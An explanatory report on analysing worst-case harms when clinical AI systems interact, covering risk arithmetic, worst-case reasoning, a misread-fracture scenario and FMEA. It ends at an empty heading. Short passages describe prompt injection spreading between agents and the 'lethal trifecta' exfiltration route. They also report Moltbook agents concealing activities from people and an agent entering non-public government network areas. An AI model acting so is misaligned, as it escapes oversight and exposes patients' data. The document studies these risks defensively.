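# Worst-case scenario analysis for interactions between autonomous AI systems in clinical care

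## How do AI systems in clinical care come to affect one another?

Worst-case scenario analysis means working out in advance how badly a system could fail and by what steps. Aviation and the chemical industry have practised it for decades. Hospitals now have reason to use it too, because they are adding AI systems that watch patients, estimate risks, set doses, book visits and allocate beds, and several of these may act on the same patient in one day. Makers usually test their products alone, which gives little information about what happens when two products treat the same patient at once.

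### Three kinds of system

Most of the evidence concerns closed-loop devices, prediction models or language-model agents, which differ in how far they go before a person steps in.

A closed-loop device measures a bodily variable and adjusts treatment by itself to keep the variable at a target, called the set point. Automated insulin pumps are a familiar example. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G receives a glucose reading from a sensor under the skin every five minutes, raises or lowers the flow of insulin in response, and adds correction doses when glucose runs high. The wearer still enters the carbohydrate in each meal, but nobody approves the automatic adjustments.

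A prediction model estimates a patient's risk of an outcome and leaves clinicians to decide what to do. Epic, whose electronic health record many American hospitals use, supplies one for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model recalculates a risk score at short intervals from the data in the record, and a high score can set off an alert. A nurse or doctor then decides whether to examine the patient, draw blood or start antibiotics.

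A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to plan steps and act through other software. Doctronic, a well-documented clinical example, has handled prescription renewals for people in Utah since January 2026, under an agreement in which the state waives certain rules for a trial period. The patient uploads identification, names a medicine and pays $4, and the program checks a shared pharmacy database for an earlier prescription. According to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), the agreement covers 192 drugs, none of them controlled substances. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that the program may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan, and must pass complex or contradictory cases to a doctor.

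*Approaching autonomy in medical artificial intelligence* (Bitterman, Aerts and Mak, 2020) offers a test of autonomy, which *Emerging Risks of AI-to-AI Interactions in Health Care* (Athni, 2026) applies to systems that interact. In an autonomous system, the AI rather than a person monitors events, carries out the response and handles the fallback, meaning whatever has to happen when the normal response fails. None of the three examples fully meets this test. The pump monitors and responds, but the wearer takes over when the sensor fails for long. The sepsis model only monitors. Doctronic can respond within limits, and its fallback is a doctor. Products with a narrow task come closer. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* places IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, at the top level, full automation.

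A newer scale turns on who authorizes the action. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, distinguish five levels:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| A0 | Supplies information |
| A1 | Gives advice |
| A2 | Prepares an order that a person must confirm |
| A3 | Acts within set bounds, with no approval of the individual case |
| A4 | Manages care and adapts as it goes |

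They apply the scale to one task in one workflow, so a single product can be rated A1 for one task and A3 for another. The step from A2 to A3 matters most for interactions because from A3 on, no person reviews the individual case before the action takes effect. The labels vary in meaning between publications. In *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, A2 already covers agents that carry out bounded actions themselves and need explicit human authorization only for sensitive steps.

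### Four channels

Two AI systems interact when one affects what the other receives, decides or brings about. They can do so without exchanging data or running in the same building.

AI systems can affect one another through the patient's body, even without any other connection between them. For example, an agent might renew a patient's steroid tablets, which raise blood sugar, and the patient's insulin pump might give more insulin day after day to compensate. When the tablets run out, blood sugar falls, and a pump that has adapted to the higher demand can give too much insulin for a while. Devices that control blood pressure and sedation can affect each other in the same way, because sedatives also lower blood pressure.

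A second channel is the health record, where one program's output becomes another's input. A note-taking program might list as current a drug that the patient stopped last month. A renewal agent then reads the list, treats the entry as the doctor's own, and prepares a prescription for another three months' supply. Weeks can pass between the note and the renewal, and by then nobody may remember that software wrote the entry.

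AI systems affect one another faster through direct messages. A patient's agent asks a clinic's telephone agent for "a follow-up visit" and leaves out the chest pain the patient mentioned that morning. The clinic's agent applies its booking rules correctly to the request it received and offers a slot in three weeks. Athni gives the example of an X-ray reader that passes a wrong fracture label to two other agents, and he points out that the first system in such a chain has an outsized influence on everything after it. Deliberate attacks can spread the same way. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, and a single infected agent can pass the effect to every agent that relies on its output.

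Athni's evidence for this comes indirectly from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, where agents repeated one another's false statements through entire threads. He acknowledges that critics attribute much of the more sensational behaviour there to people prompting the agents. Moltbook is therefore only an analogy for a hospital network, and can't be used to estimate how often errors would spread in one.

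Systems also affect one another by drawing on the same beds and staff time. If two prediction models each send a ward nurse ten alerts a shift, and the nurse has time to answer fifteen, five go unanswered, although the nurse could have answered every alert from either model alone. Software that plans capacity also affects the staff time available to other systems. *Scale AI Launches Five On-Premises Hospital AI Agents* (Cross, 2026) reports that Duke Health and Queen's Health Systems have adopted a GE HealthCare product that uses bed, staffing and patient data to forecast shortages up to 72 hours ahead. If managers move nurses in response to such a forecast, they also change how quickly anyone can answer a sepsis alert on the ward the nurses left.

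### Systems with different owners

A hospital could list its own systems and study them together, but it has less control over the ones that patients and insurers bring. *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* (Hughes, 2026) reported in October that the booking company had opened its service to patients' own agents, which its chief executive called a "contrarian move" in a wary industry. On the clinic's side, *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reports that Amazon's Connect Health can now manage patients' incoming calls independently. An Amazon director said up to 60 percent of calls are routine, such as bookings and refills. When both products are used together, an appointment can be made with no person on either end of the conversation. *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026) reported in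 November that Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, thinks health systems will have to block patients' agents or build their own.

Insurers become involved through prior authorization, the request for an insurer's approval before treatment. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) lists starting these requests among the jobs that hospitals now give to agents, and an insurer may well process them with its own software. These systems have owners with different goals, and each owner can test only its own side of the exchange. A patient's agent tries to get the earliest appointment, a clinic's agent tries to keep the calendar full and orderly, and an insurer's software checks claims against a policy.

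Some agents have no acknowledged owner inside the hospital. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials, 72% of whom said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from the IT department. Brinsa gives the fuller wording, "at least occasionally", which makes the figure less dramatic. The survey was also done for Imprivata, a company that sells digital security to hospitals. Even a much lower figure would be a problem for analysing interactions, because the analysis has to start from a list of the systems present.

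### Why correct systems can do harm together

A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to harm under unfavourable conditions. The system includes the patient, the staff and every program that acts on the patient. Emergent harm arises from the programs in combination and is not visible when each is examined alone.

In a hypothetical case, a patient with heart failure takes sacubitril-valsartan, which can raise blood potassium. A hospital monitoring program detects a high potassium result and enters an instruction in the record to stop the drug until a doctor has seen the patient. The patient, who has not read the instruction, asks an online agent for another 90 days' supply. The agent finds a valid earlier prescription, asks about side effects, receives reassuring answers and sends the renewal to the pharmacy.

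The interaction is that the second program has undone the work of the first, even though both did what their makers specified. The hazard is that the patient keeps taking the drug while their potassium is high. If the patient also has failing kidneys or misses an appointment, the outcome can be a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

The weak point in this example also exists in practice. Sacubitril-valsartan is on Doctronic's list, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites researchers who reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that they found nothing in the public materials to show that the program can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. Without that access, a rule that sends difficult cases to a doctor cannot respond to problems that appear only in those records. In May the state considered whether to make access to the patient's existing record a condition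 of the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the benefits of access against the information American clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. That is a fair comparison, since a hurried doctor may also renew without looking at the latest blood test. The program also has to ask about side effects and drug interactions, and a pharmacist can refer any renewal to a physician. The patient in the example would come to harm only if all of these safeguards missed the problem.

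Such cases are hard to find because a system is judged correct against a specification, and every specification depends on assumptions about the system's surroundings. The monitoring program's makers assumed that an instruction in the record would reach whoever renewed the drug. The makers of the two alert models assumed that a nurse would have time to respond. A second system can make such an assumption false without changing the first one's code, and a tester who checks each product against its own specification will pass both. Athni's fracture example is different because it begins with a mistake. A more accurate X-ray reader would make that mistake rarer, but greater accuracy would not help the patient with high potassium.

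### How far autonomy had come by late 2026

Insulin pumps have adjusted doses by themselves for years, but Athni wrote in March 2026 that most autonomous medical systems were still in development or pilot phases. In November, Ardic (2026) reviewed the literature on clinical agents and found mainly technical validation studies, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with little prospective evaluation in routine care.

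Lack of ability does not explain this. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a paper in *Nature*, describes an agent that took histories, ordered tests, made diagnoses and proposed treatments, and that outperformed experienced clinicians. It did so in a sandboxed record system, separate from real care. Such a test can show very little about how the agent would behave among the other systems in a working hospital.

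In Utah, authority over prescription renewals is passing slowly from doctors to software, even though the state supports the change. Under the contract's three phases, doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them, the next 1,000 afterwards, and then a sample of 5 to 10% each month. (Nonalgorithmic gives the first threshold as 250 requests in each group of medicines, which would make the supervised period much longer.) In July doctors were still reviewing every order, and the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Data that Doctronic reported to the state show 2,317 requests from January through September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Among the renewals under review, 13 raised safety concerns on which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the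 AI. The company reports 97% agreement between the AI and doctors, and no adverse events.

Other projects are following. Utah has authorized an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's experiment (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). Epic is exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*, October 2026). It also plans a tool for 2027 that would let health systems build agents without writing code, which would greatly increase the number of organizations making them. In the Imprivata survey, 28% of organizations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them, though these figures include agents for administrative work.

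### The record of incidents

Bettelheim describes two real incidents with agents, both breaches of privacy or security. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent researching health spending in Australia got into non-public parts of a government network holding information on the national health programme. The older incident, at an Ontario hospital in September 2024, is more relevant here. An AI note-taker joined a meeting of liver specialists through the calendar of a physician who had left fifteen months before, transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the result to 65 people, twelve of whom no longer worked there. Brinsa stresses that nobody had hacked or forged anything, and that the invitation, the calendar and the account all worked. The breach therefore has the form of an emergent harm, although only one of the parts was an AI system and the harm was to the patients' privacy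 rather than their health.

Utah's early safety record is uninformative on this point. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But a licensed practitioner was authorizing every renewal at that stage, so the result reflects the practitioners as much as the software.

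Neither Athni nor Bettelheim reports a case in which one AI system injured a patient by acting on another. This offers little reassurance, since one wrote a commentary and the other a news story, and neither describes a search of incident databases. The obvious places to search are MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's public file of reports on medical devices, and the AI Incident Database, which covers every industry. Even a thorough search might miss such cases, because someone has to suspect an interaction before reporting it. Staff could easily report harm caused by an interaction between two products as a fault in one of them, or not report it at all because they attributed it to the patient's illness.

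## What is a worst case, and how is a scenario written?

Incident reports contain so little information about harm from interactions between AI systems that hospitals have to estimate it in advance. Medical device makers already do this for single products. Their calculations are a good starting point, but they give wrong results when products interact.

### Probability and severity

The arithmetic comes from ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), an international standard that covers software as well as hardware. It defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The standard does not specify acceptable levels of risk, so each manufacturer has to set its own criteria.

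*A Farewell to Harms* (Gorczyca, Arndt and colleagues, 2024) describes the chain of causes behind this definition, in which a hazard leads through a series of events to a hazardous situation, which then leads to harm. ISO uses "hazard" for any potential source of harm and "hazardous situation" for a circumstance that exposes someone to a hazard. Systems engineers use "hazard" for a state of the whole system, which is closer to ISO's "hazardous situation".

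The paper's example is an insulin pump that vibrates to warn its wearer of a problem. The vibration mechanism fails, the wearer notices nothing, too little insulin reaches the body (the hazardous situation), and the wearer loses consciousness (the harm). To reduce the risk, the maker adds a flashing light, repeats the warning, and has the pump sound an alarm if the wearer does not respond.

The standard's annex on risk concepts gives the probability of harm as P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose a dosing program sets a dangerous dose once in 1,000 treatments, and one dangerous dose in 20 injures the patient. The probability of injury is 1/1,000 × 1/20, or 1 in 20,000. A hospital that gives 100,000 treatments a year would expect five injuries a year.

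The two probabilities call for different remedies. Better software lowers P1, while a nurse who checks on the patient an hour later lowers P2. Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, apply the split to an AI test that misses a disease. The missed diagnosis creates the hazardous situation, and harm to the patient then depends on how the disease develops and whether a later test finds it. According to Outsourced Pharma (2021), analysts who look only for faults often assume that a hazardous situation always ends in harm. In the dosing example, that assumption would raise the estimate from five injuries a year to 100.

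Some practitioners doubt that anyone can put real numbers into the formula. In Bills and O'Leary's forum exchange *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), O'Leary called the split "pedagogical and not practical" and pointed out that the annex creates no requirements. Gorczyca and colleagues note that the "probabilities" in manufacturers' files are often just positions on a company's own scale, much like the scores in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Haimerl and Reich assume that each step on such a scale multiplies the risk by ten. A scale that coarse can tolerate fairly rough estimates, but interactions can produce errors of several steps.

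### Why interactions break the usual sums

Suppose two programs treat the same patients, and each makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 treatments. If the errors are independent, both occur in the same treatment once in a million cases (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). At 100,000 treatments a year, that is once every ten years.

Suppose the second program reads the first one's output, and half of the first program's errors cause an error in the second. Both programs then make an error in one case in 2,000 (1/1,000 × 1/2), 500 times as often. The same hospital would have 50 double errors a year, or about one a week.

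The probability that errors A and B both occur is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B *given A*. Testing each AI product alone gives the separate error rates of A and B, but measuring the conditional probability requires running the products together.

Routine monitoring could easily miss the change. The second program still makes its own errors at a rate of 1 per 1,000, and the first program's errors add about 0.5 per 1,000, so the second program's overall error rate rises from 1 to about 1.5 per 1,000. A hospital that tracked only this rate would see a modest rise in errors while double errors became 500 times as common.

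Haimerl and Reich describe the usual practice, which is to treat the separate risks as independent and add them up. They explain that otherwise a manufacturer could not reduce the risks one at a time, and they leave more complex combinations outside the scope of their paper. Adding is in fact correct for the injuries that each product causes by itself, even if the errors are correlated. But two products on one ward need a third term:

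expected harm = harm from A alone + harm from B alone + harm that needs both

The makers' risk files will contain the first two terms. Neither maker has the information to work out the third, and whether the law requires anyone to do so is a separate question.

The third term can be large even if neither product ever makes an error. For the patient with high potassium, whose heart drug one program stops and another renews, P1 depends on how often a patient asks for a renewal while an instruction to stop the drug is in effect, not on an error rate. If a stop lasts two weeks and patients renew every 90 days, at times unrelated to the stop, about one stop in six (14/90) will coincide with a renewal request.

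Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, call the risk of such emergent harm a "lack of system-level safety". They cite the computer scientist John Rushby, who distinguishes two causes. Components may interact in a way nobody anticipated, as the two programs do when one renews what the other has stopped. A component may also behave unexpectedly along a known connection, as when a wrong value passes down an ordinary data feed. An analyst with a list of data feeds would find it easier to spot the wrong value, but could still miss the renewal problem.

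### Should the worst case decide?

Before two products have run together, it may be impossible to estimate how often they will cause harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), gives interacting components as one reason forecasts can be unreliable. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for situations where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them.

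An analyst in that position can still describe a worst case, which is the most severe outcome that the analysis treats as possible under its stated assumptions. The assumptions are essential because without them the analyst could always imagine something worse. The sociologist Lee Clarke, whose book on disasters had described the flooding of New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina, said in *An Interview with Lee Clarke* that "worst cases can always be worse." He had expected Katrina itself to be worse, because scenarios had predicted that the Mississippi would overflow, and it did not. A hospital might therefore assume a wrong reading on a busy night with normal staffing, and leave out a simultaneous power cut.

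People disagree about how much weight a worst case deserves, and the dispute is easier to judge with a specific decision in mind. Athni's example of the misread X-ray involves three agents in the emergency department of a trauma centre. Agent A examines X-rays of the long bones and classifies any fracture. Agent B decides which patients get a room first, and Agent C helps with triage and allocates the department's resources. Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to use these agents. In the worst case, Agent A labels a complex fracture as simple, the patient waits too long, and surgeons have to amputate the leg.

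Clarke would want the hospital to think this case through. In *Worst Cases* (2005), he argues that modern societies equate reason with probability, and so dismiss unlikely events without asking what would happen if they occurred. He proposes "possibilistic" thinking, which starts from the consequences. People who buy life insurance already think this way, because they buy it even though they don't expect to die today. His article *Possibilistic thinking* adds that large disasters don't provide the kind of distribution that probability theory needs, but it also says that he doesn't want to ignore likelihood.

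A review based only on Agent A's accuracy might end once someone reported that the agent was right 98% of the time. If hospital staff instead ask what happens when it is wrong about the worst fracture of the night, they will discover in one meeting, without needing any probabilities, that Agents B and C both rely on its label.

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2010) argues that this style of reasoning leads to bad decisions because people imagine the worst outcome and then act as if it were certain. They also ignore the downsides of the precaution and expect anyone who proposes something new to prove that disaster is impossible. The same reasoning can support opposite conclusions. When volcanic ash from Iceland threatened aircraft, allowing flights might have caused a crash, but stopping them might have kept donor organs from reaching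 patients in time.

The hospital faces the same difficulty. If it rejects the agents, a patient with a complex fracture may lose a leg after waiting hours because no one has had time to look at the X-ray. The worst case is equally bad with and without the agents, so the hospital cannot use it to decide whether to adopt them. Schneier's objection therefore defeats any rule that a hospital should reject a system because someone can describe a catastrophe.

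Schneier's objection applies less to Clarke, who recommends considering consequences alongside probabilities. Schneier was also writing about terrorism, where he thought public fear had exaggerated a small risk. Few people are afraid of a program that allocates rooms, so a hospital is more likely to overlook its risks than to exaggerate them. Schneier's preferred alternative, a proper calculation of probabilities, also requires data that may not exist until the agents have worked together for some time.

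Sunstein examines a strict form of worst-case reasoning called the maximin rule, under which one compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, argues that regulators who followed this rule would generally reduce people's well-being. He finds it attractive under four conditions:

- The worst outcome is very bad and not improbable.
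- It is improbable, but so bad that preventing it is still worth the cost on average.
- Extreme outcomes are more probable than usual.
- Nobody can assign probabilities at all.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis covers the first two conditions. For decisions without probabilities, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what one gives up by avoiding it. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10, and another's from −6 to 15. Maximin favours the first. That is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is trivial and 15 is much better than 10.

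These questions are more useful for deciding how to use the agents than whether to use them. For example, Athni suggests that the on-call radiologist should review Agent A's classification. This would close the main route to the worst case, but it would take up the radiologist's time and cause some delay for each patient. To decide whether to use the agents at all, the hospital has to compare ordinary results, such as waiting times and the number of complex fractures that staff miss, because the worst outcomes are alike with or without the agents.

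An example with invented numbers shows how the hospital can judge whether the time spent on reviews is reasonable. Suppose the department treats 4,000 long-bone fractures a year, 400 of them complex, and Agent A labels one in 50 complex fractures as simple. That gives eight dangerous labels a year. If each review takes three minutes, reviewing all 4,000 cases takes 200 hours a year.

The hospital does not know how many of the eight patients would suffer a lasting injury. If it can agree that the proportion lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in 5, the agents would cause between 0.08 and 1.6 such injuries a year. A review that caught every error would then take between 125 and 2,500 hours for each injury it prevented. Sunstein recommends this kind of breakeven analysis where people can agree on limits but not on a probability. A hospital that would accept even 2,500 hours can go ahead with the review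 without knowing the true proportion. But that is more than a working year for one radiologist. A hospital that finds this too much might limit the review to patients in severe pain, or collect better data first.

Sunstein (2006) warns in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that politicians may delay precautions without good reason when the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later. Hospital managers could put off committing the radiologist's 200 hours in the same way. The opposite mistake is to try to prevent everything. Sunstein notes that a society which paid to remove every uncertain catastrophe might have nothing left for severe harms that were 90% likely. Forty AI products form 780 possible pairs, and no hospital could afford a separate safeguard for each. Worst-case reasoning is therefore better for finding dangers than for deciding how much to spend on them.

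### From a worst case to a scenario

"The patient loses a leg" is a worst case but not yet a scenario, because it doesn't explain how the loss comes about. A scenario supplies the steps, so that other people can check whether each is possible and where someone could intervene. Writing one involves five tasks:

1. Choose the loss.
2. Draw the systems and the links between them.
3. Pick a trigger.
4. Trace each step from the trigger to the loss.
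5. State what would stop each step.

Starting with the loss, rather than with the systems, keeps the analyst from diagramming the whole hospital. If the loss is a patient's leg, for example, the diagram needs only the people and programs that can delay that patient's treatment.

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius and colleagues present Agentology, a graphical notation that is useful for drawing and tracing scenarios. They use it for electricity networks and social welfare, not medicine. It has two types of diagram.

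A structure diagram shows who can affect whom. It has different symbols for software that always responds in the same way, software whose response can vary, people, the trigger, and the final effect. Different types of line show one agent informing another or handing it a task, two agents communicating, or two agents coordinating through a change in their surroundings. In a hospital, the last type of line can represent a link through a patient's body or a shared nurse.

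A process diagram shows the order of events. Each step is a box, and solid arrows lead from one step to the next. Dashed arrows pointing backwards show feedback, where a later step changes an earlier one. The actions of individual agents are at the bottom of the diagram, and the behaviour of the whole system is above them.

The study's simplest scenario concerns trading programs in an electricity market. A favourable forecast for renewable energy gives several programs a signal to buy, and their purchases raise the price slightly. Other programs and human traders follow the price trend and buy as well. Trade news then reports the rising price, which attracts more buyers and strengthens the original signal. The price can climb far above what the electricity costs to generate and then collapse, even though every program has followed its rules. The researchers note that real traders would not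 follow a trend forever, but argue that even a short phase of imitation could destabilize the market.

In this example, feedback only reinforces the original movement. The researchers expect such loops to cause instability, and expect stability where reinforcing and restraining feedback balance each other. In a hospital, a nurse provides restraining feedback by re-examining waiting patients and raising the priority of those who have got worse. An analyst should therefore mark such checks on the diagram and ask whether any of the programs could weaken them.

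The method has two limits. Darius and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst cannot tell from a system's structure exactly what effect will emerge, only what form it is likely to take. They also regard feedback as necessary for emergence, but this condition is too narrow for a search for clinical harm. The potassium case involves no loop, so an analyst who looked only for dashed arrows would miss it.

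### The misread fracture, step by step

Athni's outline ends with Agents B and C acting on the wrong label and reinforcing each other's decisions. The full scenario below adds hypothetical clinical details and times to this outline.

The loss is permanent damage to the leg from compartment syndrome, a condition in which pressure inside an injured limb cuts off the blood supply to the muscle. Surgeons have only a few hours to relieve it. The structure diagram needs the three agents, the patient, a nurse and a radiologist. Information lines run from Agent A to Agents B and C. Agent C also affects the nurse, because it decides where staff should work. The trigger is a wrong label on a busy night, with normal staffing and no other fault.

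| Time after X-ray | What happens | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Agent A labels a shin bone broken into several pieces as a simple fracture. | A radiologist confirms the label before other agents can use it. |
| 2 minutes | Agent B gives the patient low priority for a room, so the patient stays in the waiting area. | Agent B also takes account of pain and a nurse's examination. |
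| 2 minutes | Agent C gives the patient low priority for treatment and moves the waiting-area nurse to a busier area. | Managers set a minimum number of nurses that Agent C cannot change. |
| 10 minutes | Agents B and C read each other's decisions and treat them as further evidence that the injury is minor. | Each decision carries a note of its source, so that neither agent counts one label twice. |
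| 90 minutes | The leg swells and the pain gets worse, but no nurse is there to notice. | A nurse re-examines every patient with a fracture at fixed times. |
| 4 hours | A radiologist corrects the label in the record, but Agents B and C do not update their decisions. | A correction makes both agents run again and alerts the nurse in charge. |

In the table, a single error raises both P1 and P2, which the formula P1 × P2 can hide. Agent A's wrong label creates the hazardous situation, in which a badly injured patient waits without treatment. Through Agent C, the same label also takes away the nurse who might have noticed in time. A hospital that estimated P2 from records made before it had the agents, when a nurse was always in the waiting area, would underestimate the risk.

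The agents also make the judgments about the patient less independent. If a triage nurse and a room coordinator each examined the patient, both would have to misjudge the injury before the patient waited for hours. Because Agents B and C both use Agent A's label, one error in that label is enough to mislead both. A second opinion helps only if it uses separate evidence, such as the patient's pain.

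Writers can test a scenario by removing one step at a time and asking whether the loss would still occur. The patient still waits without the mutual reinforcement at ten minutes, so the scenario does not depend on that step. If the nurse stays in the waiting area, someone will probably notice the swelling. The minimum staffing level is therefore a strong safeguard and may cost less than having a radiologist review every X-ray. It would also protect patients given the wrong priority for some other reason.

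The analyst can use the same diagram for other triggers. The X-ray might belong to a different patient, Agent A's label might arrive an hour late, or an attacker might use prompt injection. The analyst may not think of all of these from the diagram alone. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst searches more methodically by considering how each command in a system could be unsafe.

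The choice of diagram depends on the type of loss. For a leak of patient records, the analyst can check the structure diagram for what the programmer Simon Willison, cited by Athni, calls the "lethal trifecta": an agent's access to private data, its exposure to untrusted content, and its ability to send data out. Checking each agent separately can miss this combination, because one agent might read patients' emails, pass a hidden instruction to a second agent that can open records, and send the records it gets back to the attacker.

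### How much Moltbook adds

The weakest step in the fracture scenario is the one at ten minutes, when Agents B and C reinforce each other. Athni's evidence that agents behave like this comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents there repeated false statements, and they often concealed their activities from people and shared information selectively, in ways their creators had not expected. They also formed hierarchies, in which an agent named Shellraiser became dominant, others such as KingMolt competed for influence, and some took subordinate roles. Athni suggests that a triage agent in a hospital might similarly begin to override the agents that diagnose patients or allocate resources.

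The main objection is that people drove much of this behaviour. Critics also point to attention-seeking posts and contaminated training data, and Athni accepts that human tampering may have produced the hierarchies. If so, Moltbook is poor evidence that agents form hierarchies on their own. The objection is weaker against the idea that errors spread, because people also write much of what hospital agents read, and a false statement in a medical record can do harm whether a person or a program first entered it.

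Moltbook is also designed differently from the emergency department. Its agents could reply to any post, whereas a room-allocation program may receive only a few fixed items of data. Most of the fracture scenario does not depend on the analogy, because the hospital has connected Agents B and C so that they act on Agent A's label. Before deployment, the hospital can check whether B and C could also reinforce each other by finding out whether either receives the other's decisions. If neither does, even indirectly through the patient's record, the analyst can delete the reinforcement step.

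## Do methods that examine one part at a time find interaction hazards?

The fracture scenario starts from a loss that someone has already thought of. Safety engineers often start instead from the parts of a system and ask how each could go wrong. Two methods that do this are decades older than clinical AI. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines the steps of a process, and a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) examines the flows between steps, such as liquid in a pipe or a message between two programs.

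### Scoring one failure at a time

FMEA dates from a US military manual of 1949, and NASA and the car industry took it up before hospitals did, as PSQH's *Healthcare FMEA in the Veterans Health Administration* recounts. A hospital team begins by choosing a risky process and drawing it as a flowchart. For each step, the team lists the failure modes, which DeRosier, Stalhandske and colleagues (2002), in *Using Health Care Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, define as the ways in which a step can fail to accomplish its purpose. The team notes the causes and effects of each failure, then scores it from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often it happens) and for detection (how hard it is to notice before it does harm). Multiplying the scores gives a number between 1 and 1,000:

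risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The team works down from the highest number and recommends changes. With invented scores, a worksheet for the three agents in the emergency department might look like this:

| Step | Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A classifies the X-ray | Labels a complex fracture as simple | 7 | 3 | 4 | 84 |
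| Agent B decides who gets a room first | None: a simple fracture gets low priority | – | – | – | – |
| Agent C allocates staff | None: minor injuries need fewer nurses | – | – | – | – |

The worksheet has a row for Agent A because it wrongly labelled the fracture "simple". It has no rows for Agents B and C because both treated a "simple" fracture as designed. The worksheet therefore omits the two decisions that turn the wrong label into a dangerous wait.

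A careful team could fill the empty rows by describing the purposes more broadly. If Agent B's purpose is to get the most urgent patients into rooms, leaving a badly injured patient in the waiting area is a failure, and a wrong label is one of its causes. The definition of a failure mode allows either a broad or a narrow purpose. But a maker who analyses Agent B alone will probably choose the narrower one, since the maker can't take responsibility for labels from someone else's product.

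A less obvious fault in the scores is that the team gave detection a 4 on the assumption that a nurse would be in the waiting area, but Agent C moves the nurse. If the team rescored detection at 9, the risk priority number would rise from 84 (7 × 3 × 4) to 189 (7 × 3 × 9). *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) treats anything above 125 as high risk in radiotherapy. By that standard, Agent A's error is high-risk only when the nurse is away, and nothing in Agent A's row would prompt the team to check Agent C before scoring the error.

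Multiplication also hides important differences. Scores of 10 × 2 × 2 and 2 × 5 × 4 both come to 40, although only the first may involve a death. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain that multiplying the scores is a mathematical mistake because they are ranks. An 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of three ranks has no definite meaning. As a result, a one-point disagreement about severity, the first number, can take 3 × 8 × 8 from 192 to 256 but 8 × 3 × 8 only from 192 to 216.

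### The version for health care

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national hospital network, had a different problem with ordinary FMEA. Almost any failure in care could injure someone, so staff kept rating severity at 10. DeRosier and colleagues describe the replacement, Health Care FMEA, in which the VA trained all 163 of its medical centres in August 2001. The VHA National Center for Patient Safety's *Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (HFMEA)* (2021) shows that the department was still teaching the method twenty years later.

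In this version, the team rates severity and probability on four levels each and reads a hazard score from 1 to 16 off a table. "Frequent" means several times a year, and "remote" means once in 5 to 30 years. The team follows a decision tree instead of multiplying by a detection rating. A failure stays on the list if it scores at least 8 or is a "single point weakness", meaning that the failure of one step makes the whole process fail. The team can then drop the failure if an effective control already exists or if the problem is so obvious that staff would catch it.

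DeRosier and colleagues illustrate the tree with gas cylinders. Relying on a cylinder's colour to identify the gas is a single point weakness, because chipped paint and poor light can mislead staff. Connectors that fit only the right gas are an effective control.

Asking about single point weaknesses brings the team close to searching for interactions. Agent A's label is a single point weakness because Agents B and C both rely on it, so the team would keep it on the list even with a hazard score of 4. But the team will notice this only if all three agents are on the flowchart, and DeRosier and colleagues advise teams to narrow their scope. In their example of a blood test for prostate cancer, the team studies how the laboratory analyses the sample and leaves out how doctors order the test and receive the result.

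Narrowing the scope of an analysis is sensible when people have little time. One hospital had planned to review all its medication dispensing, and got a more useful analysis by looking only at drugs taken by mouth. But a narrower scope tends to leave out handovers between programs.

The final step of the VA's method partly makes up for this. The team must test its proposed changes and confirm that they have not created weaknesses in other, interdependent systems. A hospital could apply the same test whenever it installs a new agent, even if no FMEA team proposed the change.

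### Questioning a message

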